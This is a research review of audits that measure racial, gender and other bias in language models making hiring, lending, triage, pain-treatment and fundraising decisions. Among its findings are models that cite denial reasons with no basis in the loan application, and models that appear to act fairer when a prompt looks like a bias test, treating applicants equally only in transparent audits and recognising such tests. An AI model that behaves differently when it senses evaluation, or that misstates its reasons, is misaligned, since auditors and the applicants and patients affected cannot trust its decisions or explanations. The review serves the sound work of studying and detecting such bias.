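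The researchers then tried to remove the information inside the model. While a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for descriptions of White people and for descriptions of Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u in which the numbers change with race. As the model read a résumé, they replaced each set of activations v with

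v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every résumé has the same middle value in that direction. They did the same for gender, at every layer of the network.

On the open models, this editing reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1 point, where anti-bias instructions alone had left gaps of up to 11. When the researchers added an alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured people linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over people linked to Georgetown and Emory. Editing reduced this gap too, although the researchers had derived the edit from other text. Editing also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell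 access to closed models don't usually provide.

More context can also hurt the groups it helped in Karvonen and Marks's study. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement and asked six open models how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate whose profile explicitly stated their gender or race. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of women. Advertisements that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. In the main gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording (for example, from Patient Care Coordinator to Regional Director), so the adjectives may not be the only cause. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

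### Résumés without names

Many employers hide names from recruiters to prevent this kind of discrimination, but other details on a résumé can still act as proxies for ethnicity and gender. The 4,100 résumés in Tan and colleagues' Singapore audit, described above, contained no names, but had added details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might list Malay as a language and volunteering at a mosque, and another might list Mandarin and building computers as a hobby.

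Models could identify the groups easily. On a scale where 1 means perfect classification, they scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. To see which details mattered, the researchers removed them one kind at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash. Language revealed almost everything about ethnicity. Without it, or any other detail, the ethnicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Gender depended on a combination of clues:

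| Details on the résumé | Gender score |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.98 |

Deleting one revealing hobby will therefore not hide an applicant's gender. Human readers were equally good at inferring gender and ethnicity. Thirty-two volunteers who saw all the details scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

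The models most often ranked résumés with the details of Chinese men first. They ranked Chinese and Caucasian groups highest, and Malay and Indian groups lowest. When they scored résumés separately, they gave men higher scores than women in all four ethnic groups. Recent models that showed no bias against minority names in American audits might therefore still disadvantage minorities through other cues, though the studies cannot be compared directly because they cover different groups in different countries.

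One objection is that the details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues answer that the groups ranked in a similar order whether an occupation was dominated by men, dominated by women or mixed. They also tested résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs with no specific language requirement, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. A model might still have treated Mandarin as useful in a country where most people are Chinese. The researchers also deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so the size of the gaps does not measure how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

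### Which path does a difference take?

An audit with identical qualifications isolates the effect of a cue, but real applicants differ in many ways at once. For example, women in an occupation may have fewer years of experience than men, as well as different names. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) used US population statistics to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, with age, gender, race, education, experience, name and home state varying together roughly as they do among real workers. Models scored the résumés, and the researchers estimated how much of the difference in scores between groups came through each path from group to score.

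For gender, Yu and colleagues start with the total effect, which is the average score if all applicants were men minus the average if all were women. Education, experience, name and state also change to whatever they would have been for an applicant of that gender. The total effect consists of a direct effect, which remains when gender changes but those four features stay as they were, and an indirect effect, which comes through the features. Yu and colleagues then separate the part of the indirect effect that comes through education and experience from the part that comes through name and state, because US law may accept a disparity that arises from job-related qualifications but not one that arises from proxies.

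Suppose men score 1 point higher than women overall. Their longer work histories add 3 points, their names and addresses subtract 1, and the direct effect subtracts 1. When qualifications are equal, the model scores men 2 points lower than women, even though the overall gap suggests a slight preference for men.

Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. In 53 of them, significant effects came through both qualifications and proxies. In six the difference came only through qualifications, and in another six only through proxies. In six more, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have seen no problem. Some résumés were images with a photograph of the applicant, and adding the photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

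The direct effect is the hardest to interpret. It appeared in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé did not state gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait from other features. But a model can respond only to the text it is given, so the effect must come from something in that text. A likely source is information in the names that is lost when the estimate groups them into broad categories. Some of the "direct" effect may therefore be a proxy effect that the method missed.

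The labels also involve a value judgement. Yu and colleagues count years of experience as a legitimate qualification, but a woman may have fewer because she took time off to care for children. They accept that other classifications are possible. They have not yet tested the method on a model with a deliberately added bias, which would show whether it can find the right path.

### Hired more often, paid less

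Most of these audits test one kind of judgement, but in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models to rate how qualified a candidate was from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them, and choose what total pay to offer. They used 120 real résumés with male or female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. The work comes from a 2024 thesis, so the models are old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

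The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model's earlier decision to hire a woman could not have caused it to offer her less.

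A second study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in adjectives as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" in the women's.

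The researchers swapped the names, titles and pronouns on 300 résumés but left the descriptions unchanged, to separate the effects of the two. Three of four models gave the man a salary 1.2% to 1.5% higher than the woman's when acting as an ordinary recruiter. Only one model favored the man when acting as a senior expert. Masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in every model and in both roles. Much of the pay gap therefore came from how the résumé described the person, which may reflect a stereotype held by its writer.

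Auditing a model with a single question could be misleading, as two studies of DeepSeek models show. In Gao and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 called women back 2.12 points more often than men. In the salary study, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter estimated a 1.5% higher salary for the same résumé when it had a man's name and pronouns. The two studies may have used different versions, but an auditor who saw only the callbacks would conclude that women had the advantage.

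Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. A plain question about hiring may resemble such a test more than a question about pay does, but neither study tested this.

### Why a gap in the other direction is still unequal treatment

Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring tool that systematically favours one group fails to treat people equally, whichever group it favours. They reject the view that a model preferring Black applicants corrects an injustice because human employers have often preferred White ones. Llama-3.1-8B called back the Black applicant and rejected an identical White one in 2,183 pairs, and did the reverse in 1,460, so the rejected applicant in each of these pairs lost an interview because of a name. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids discrimination by race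 or sex, including against White people and men.

People who support preferences for disadvantaged groups may find this too strict, but they would still have reasons to object to these particular preferences. No one decided how large the preferences should be, and adding a paragraph about the company can increase them fivefold. They depend on distinctive names, so they can benefit people who haven't faced discrimination and miss people who have. They may not benefit the whole group either, as An and colleagues' results for Black men show. And a model that favours a woman for an interview may later offer her a lower salary.

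Most newer models do not penalise the same names as older ones, even though they learn from much the same kind of text. The audits therefore also rule out the simplest account of how stereotypes affect decisions, in which a model learns an association from text and applies it unchanged to each applicant. Something, most likely post-training, must weaken or reverse the association's effect on how a model judges a person. The associations themselves may remain. Models still produced gaps in the traditional direction on the Singapore résumés and in the salary estimates, where the cue was less obvious or the question less familiar as a test of fairness. But neither Tan and colleagues nor Gerszberg and colleagues separately measured which traits their models associated with each group, so they cannot tell whether a stereotype caused those gaps.

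## Controlled audits of lending and medical decisions

In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more strongly than any other model. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model refused more mortgages when the home was in a minority neighbourhood.

The researchers started from real applications that US lenders reported for 2023 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each came from a census tract (a small area used for population statistics) where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each application, they found a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and made a second version with that tract's data. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) stayed the same. The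 two versions differed only in the lines giving the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its minority population percentage.

This produced 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters evaluated both versions in each pair under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models had to approve or deny each loan and choose a reason for each denial from the nine that lenders use in their own reports.

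Agarwal and colleagues compared denial rates in 15 combinations of state and group. Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract version of an application significantly more often than the White-tract version in all 15. The gap was largest for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model further trained on finance, had significant gaps in 13 combinations. Qwen2.5-7B had smaller ones in 11, and Mistral-7B had almost none.

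Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the results don't show how often these models would refuse ordinary applicants. Approving the White-tract version also wasn't necessarily correct. The public records leave out credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

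### More reasons for the same refusal

Applicants can use the reasons for a denial to decide what to fix before applying again. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in pairs where a model had denied both versions of an application. They found differences even in Mistral-7B, which would have passed an audit of its decisions alone. It denied 20.9% of the New York applications from Hispanic tracts, whether the application named the original tract or a White one. However, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for denying the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version, and it cited "other" in 51.3% of minority-tract denials, compared with 7.7% of White-tract denials.

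Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority-tract version in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for that version in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit information. It also cited insufficient cash in 35.3% of its denials for Hispanic tracts in New York, compared with 18.0% for the matched White tracts.

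An applicant who receives a false reason for a denial may spend months fixing the wrong problem, such as paying off cards when their credit record was not the cause. A longer list of reasons makes applying again look harder, and "other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state specific reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "other" comes close to violating it.

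To check whether the models were copying the habits of real lenders, the researchers compared each model's list of reasons with the actual lender's. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a lender cited debt and collateral, and a model cited debt, cash and "other", the similarity would be 1/4, or 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In three of the models, agreement was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though the lender had seen that version. Most of the extra reasons therefore came from the model, but the differences in agreement were tiny, at most 0.023 on average.

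A model that cites bad credit when it has no credit data has applied an assumption about a neighbourhood to a particular person. This is close to the second link in the chain from stereotype to decision. But a model's stated reasons may not have caused its decision, and here the reasons differed even when the decision was the same.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding three instructions to the model's prompt. The first was to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not discriminate, the second was to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and the third was to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

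| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Only one instruction reduced a gap substantially, and only in one model. Under the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations. The instruction to obey the law made refusals vaguer. Across all four models, minority tracts had received "other" significantly more often in 20 of the 60 combinations, and this rose to 35 with the instruction.

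These failures may be partly due to the test setup. The researchers used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on, which could have weakened any instruction in the system message.

### A stated race, a name or a neighbourhood

Two earlier audits stated the applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records and varied race and credit score. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the study found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions.

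*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models current in July 2024. In the simplest prompt, a Black or white man with a given credit score walks into a bank for a loan, and the model decides whether to approve it or what interest rate to offer. On average, several models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms. The gaps were larger than in real lending, where minority borrowers pay about 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more interest than comparable white borrowers. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model decide on loans directly, and describe their set-up as a worst case that shows what could go wrong without oversight.

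One of the models Cook and Kazinnik tested was the same version of Mistral-7B that Agarwal and colleagues used. At low credit scores it offered Black applicants higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving their loans. In both audits, asking this model only for a yes or no would have missed the disadvantage. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that anti-bias instructions hide such differences without removing them. They instead adjusted the model's internal activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring, and reduced the racial gap by about a third on average.

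Stating a person's race identifies the group clearly, but companies train their models to be careful with such words. A name is more natural but also more ambiguous, because it suggests age, class and region as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in lending when only the name changed. Every mortgage application includes a neighbourhood, but a model that marks down Black neighbourhoods also penalises the white people who live there, and does not penalise Black applicants who live elsewhere.

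Agarwal and colleagues' prompt included a line giving the tract's minority population as a percentage, so the model didn't have to infer it from an address. They call the neighbourhood a proxy for race, but this cue is more like a stated race than a postcode, and a lender could remove it by deleting the line. The audit doesn't show whether an ordinary address would have the same effect.

Removing such information can cause errors of its own. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied the repayment records of 79,251 loans from an American online lender. Its automated system, which was not a language model, used neither race nor gender. If the lender had priced risk correctly, loans to every group should have earned about the same. But loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups, and loans to women returned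 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. The lender had apparently charged women too much for their level of risk, and men and Black borrowers too little. Coots and colleagues could correct these errors by adding race and gender to the risk model, but US law forbids lenders to do so.

### Emergency triage

Doctors face no general ban on considering a patient's sex, and often have to. When a model's answer changes with the person's sex, the change is therefore harder to judge in medicine than in lending.

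Many emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to level 5 (not urgent). In Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE* — 

an audit of gender bias in this task — five models assigned levels to patients from a Boston hospital. The researchers took the age, complaint, vital signs and medications from real records and added invented first names. They then made 9,346 pairs in which only the patient's gender and name differed. With four kinds of prompt, this came to 374,275 evaluations.

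In the table, a pair counts as a flip if its two versions received different levels. The direction ratio is the number of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level divided by the number that gave it to the man, so 1 means no preference. The last two columns give both measures for a "blind" prompt that omits name, age and gender.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Flip rate, blind | Direction ratio, blind |
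|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias. It gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, it gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini-3-Flash also showed bias against women, more so among older patients. Its ratio of women to men given the less urgent level was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those over 64.

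Some of these flips may be noise. Young and Matthews checked this only for Gemini-3-Flash, by repeating 499 cases on a different hosting service from the main test. The decision changed in two of them (0.4%), so most of that model's flips came from the change of name and gender.

The blind prompt gives a rough estimate of noise in the other models, although Young and Matthews don't use it this way. Once the name, age and gender are removed, the two versions of a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise. By this measure, noise could account for about half of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips and nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.1's. But noise should produce flips against women and men about equally often, and DeepSeek-V3.1's flips went against women more than twice as often as against men. Its ratio fell to 1.00 only under the blind prompt.

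Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain how a real bias can hide behind an ordinary flip rate. They define a model's instability floor as the rate at which its answer changes when nothing in the case does. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate between two versions of a patient is

(f₁ + f₂)/2 + δ²

where f₁ and f₂ are the floors for the two versions and δ is the difference in their chances of getting a "yes". Suppose a model sends a man to intensive care in 50% of runs and an identical woman in 40%. The floors are 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which average 0.49. Adding δ², or 0.01, gives a flip rate of 0.50. The woman's chance of intensive care is ten points lower, yet this adds only one point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the flips, for example with McNemar's test.

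They also measured the floor, the share of repeated answers that differed, in six models. In the main model it was 8.7% overall, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. Across the six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a flip rate of 12% could be mostly bias in one model and mostly noise in another.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 352 real records from a children's emergency department. They added one line to each record stating a detail such as the child's race, language or housing, and told the models to ignore such details. Seven of the models gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so random variation cannot explain the changes in their answers when a line was added. The researchers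 excluded one model that was consistent on fewer than 4% of records.

The added lines changed 5.3% of triage levels in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained for triage, 16.0% in the original model, and about 41% in both GPT-OSS-120B and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT. Larger size and medical training therefore didn't guarantee stable results.

Aljohani and colleagues compared each answer with the answer to the same record without the extra line, so a change doesn't always show a preference between groups. Even adding "English" as the child's language changed 19% of the original Qwen2.5-7B's urgency levels, making 14.2% of cases less urgent and 4.8% more urgent. Comparing one label with another is more informative. A note that the family needed an interpreter made 8.8% of cases less urgent and 17.1% more urgent, which gave these children higher priority overall. The direction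 of the changes varied much less by race. "White" made 8.8% of cases less urgent and 7.1% more urgent, compared with 10.5% and 8.5% for "Non-Hispanic Black".

### Pain relief and other treatment

American doctors have long given minority patients less pain relief than white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested whether language models do the same. It covered 17 models in 24 configurations, varying settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models rated pain and made decisions about opioids for patients of four races and both sexes, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. Six cases were new, and 50 came from Q-Pain, an earlier set written by a clinician.

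None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer more often than asking again about the same patient did, by a median of half a percentage point.

Six differences did remain significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients when the prompt stated their race. With reasoning on, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For a white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

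The result is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to get more. The six new cases were too few to rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions. A pilot had included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers. An audit that kept the rating could have missed bias because the models were often copying the rating instead of assessing the pain.

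Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, mostly because of one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker. Patients named Todd Walsh received ratings much like everyone else's. If the test had used only one name per group, the difference might have looked like a bias against white men.

Other studies did find differences in treatment. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. In the largest study, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

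*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models in Omar and colleagues' study recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

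These differences don't all harm patients in the same way. A poorer patient can miss out on a useful scan, while a gay patient with a broken wrist can be given an unnecessary psychiatric assessment because of a stereotype. If we only counted how much care each group gets, the second patient would appear better off.

Omar and colleagues also repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, however, that overall rates can stay the same while many individual answers change. Such changes matter less for Omar and colleagues' main findings, which concern average differences in a consistent direction.

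### When sex or ethnicity is medically relevant

When a 30-year-old arrives at an emergency department with lower abdominal pain, a more urgent level may be correct if the patient is a woman, because the cause could be an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. A flip rate counts this change the same way as a mistake. Young and Matthews removed only 22 cases with plainly sex-linked complaints, such as pregnancy or prostate problems, so some of the remaining flips may be medically justified.

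To separate the two, clinicians can decide before the audit which traits matter for which decisions, and in which direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote such a list for their testing software. A change in the direction the list allows is not evidence of bias, but a change in the opposite direction is, and so is a consistent change for a trait with no bearing on the decision. In the example above, possible pregnancy is a reason to see women sooner, but DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman with abdominal pain the less urgent level 2.41 times as often as the man.

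Chest pain is more open to dispute, because someone might defend the less urgent level for women on the grounds that heart attacks are more common in men. But Young and Matthews cite evidence that women with acute heart problems already wait longer for evaluation, and that women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age. Placing women lower in the queue could add to that danger. The researchers did not link the flips to patient outcomes, so they cannot say which version of each pair received the right level.

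Bellibatlu and colleagues also propose that clinicians mark the range of acceptable actions for each case. If the treatment a model chooses for a man falls inside the range and the one it chooses for an otherwise identical woman falls outside, the model has made a medical error in her treatment. If both fall inside, neither treatment is wrong, but a model that regularly gives women the weaker of two acceptable painkillers still treats them unequally, and a test of accuracy would not detect this. Bellibatlu and colleagues have built the measure into their software but have not yet reported results from it.

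A model could also pass a bias test by ignoring everything the researchers add. Aljohani and colleagues ruled this out for their triage-trained model by adding facts that should change the urgency level. The model rated every case as more urgent when the child was having a seizure, and 92.6% of cases when the child was struggling to breathe and short of oxygen. They also separated race, language and housing from details that could be medically relevant, such as an ambulance crew's advance warning or fears for a child's safety at home. The original Qwen2.5-7B rated 33% of cases as more urgent after a note about safety at home, which may well be correct.

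The most direct way to check a decision is to compare it with what later happened to the patient. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to the pain audit's summary, they found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. A psychiatric history can be medically relevant, so an audit that used a list of permitted traits might have accepted those changes.

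## How the design of an audit changes its verdict

Audits of the same language model sometimes find bias in opposite directions. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had them choose one person for a job. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. The researchers then showed the same models one candidate at a time, with a biography, and asked what salary to offer. When offers differed significantly by gender, those for women's names were nearly always lower. The gaps averaged about 0.7% of salary for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3.

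The two experiments differed in both the question and the number of candidates in the prompt, so the results can't show which change reversed the direction.

David Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) reports a similar contrast. It gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and presented each pair again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman more often. When they rated CVs one at a time, the women's CVs scored only negligibly higher. The two results are compatible because, as with shortlists, a tiny but consistent difference in scores can decide every choice.

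### What an auditor has to choose

An auditor first chooses whether the model will rate an applicant, answer yes or no, rank several applicants, or divide a sum of money among them. The model can give every applicant a high rating, but moving one applicant up a ranking moves another down, and giving one a larger share of a fixed sum leaves less for the rest.

An audit can find more or less bias depending on whether it presents the model with one person or several. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). When GPT-4 had to assign a Black and a White candidate to two jobs, it tended to recommend the White candidate as an executive and the Black candidate as a secretary. Its decisions were less biased, though still not neutral, when it considered one person and answered yes or no.

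Finally, the audit can be transparent or disguised. A transparent audit puts identical applications side by side under different names. In a disguised audit the applications also differ in other ways, so no single prompt looks like a test of bias.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared closed questions, rating scales and open questions in three small models. Changing the answer format often reversed which model looked more biased.

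### FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varies the task, the number of people and the disguise while using the same 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The requests were written by hand and modelled on 1.3 million campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each claimant's name suggests their race and gender. To avoid also suggesting differences in competence or diligence, Lukk chose names that survey respondents had rated similarly on both. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked small sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in each set.

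In a transparent set, Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim might all send the same letter about their rent. In a disguised set, each of the four has a different story. One story may be more moving than another, so a single disguised set can't reveal bias. Lukk therefore rotated names, stories and positions according to a pattern called a Graeco-Latin square:

| Set | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
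|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Across the four sets, each group tells each story once and occupies each position once, so the effects of story and position should cancel out when Lukk averages each group's results.

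The direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants received 0.09 points more than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked requests against each other, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White ones, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, a difference that could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones.

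Disguising the sets made a large difference when models divided money. The typical model always split the money equally in transparent sets that varied race, but did so in just 2% of disguised sets. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the transparent sets. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones. The larger gap is about 5% of an equal share of $2,500. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

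These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so the disguised figures are hard to interpret. Suppose three models have no bias, but by chance their gaps come out at +$100, −$120 and +$80. The average is $20 with the signs included and $100 without them. Equal splitting removes this noise from the transparent sets, while the varied stories add it to the disguised ones. FairFund-Bench has no placebo condition, with four different stories under four names from the same group, which would have measured how large a gap arises by chance. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise.

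### The reason for needing help

Lukk also varied why people needed money. In one rent appeal, the claimant can't get to work because their car was damaged in an accident. In other versions, they had put off repairs or had crashed while driving drunk, with or without starting counselling afterwards. In transparent sets, people with an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused the problem. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People who showed they had taken steps to change received $795 more on average, although Grok 4.20's bonus of $3,508 raised that average considerably.

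Lukk describes the effect of the cause as roughly ten times that of a name, but the $469 gap between causes is 13 times the transparent race gap and only about four times the disguised one. Disguise also seems to shrink the effect of the cause. In a subset of disguised sets, the median model gave people whose problem had an outside cause only $165 more than people who had caused their own problem. That difference rose to $381 when the prompt told the models to consider who was "most deserving of support". The models clearly favour people who aren't to blame for their problem, but the size of the preference also depends on the audit's design.

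### Testing the reversal on jobs, loans and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal Lukk found between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or patient records in each area and added the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models rated the applications and records, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in sets of four, with ties allowed. The whole study took 40,726 requests.

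Before collecting data, the researchers decided that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.17). They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three areas and three tasks, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

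A result that isn't statistically significant can mean there is no gap or too little data to find one. Equivalence testing helps distinguish the two. Researchers choose a margin in advance, usually the smallest gap that would matter, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap they measured. If the whole interval lies within that margin of zero, they can rule out a gap as large as the margin in either direction.

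Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For job applicants' ratings, the estimated advantage of Black names was 0.047 points and the interval ended at 0.084, just inside the margin, so a small advantage about half the size of Lukk's remains plausible. For rankings, the interval from the planned 150 sets reached 0.174 positions, far outside the margin. The researchers disclose that they decided to add 600 sets after seeing this result. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black names, and the interval extended no further than 0.052 from zero, inside the margin.

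The rankings in lending and triage were not extended. The smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could exist in either area without being detected.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. The planted gaps it detected were several times larger than the ones in dispute.

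### Recognising a test

Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of application sets to find out why models treat people equally in transparent audits. Some sets contained identical applications with names from four racial groups. In others, all the names came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They also used disguised sets, and placebo sets in which the applications varied in quality but all the names came from one group.

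In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, using either a multiple-choice or an open-ended question.

| What differed within the set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
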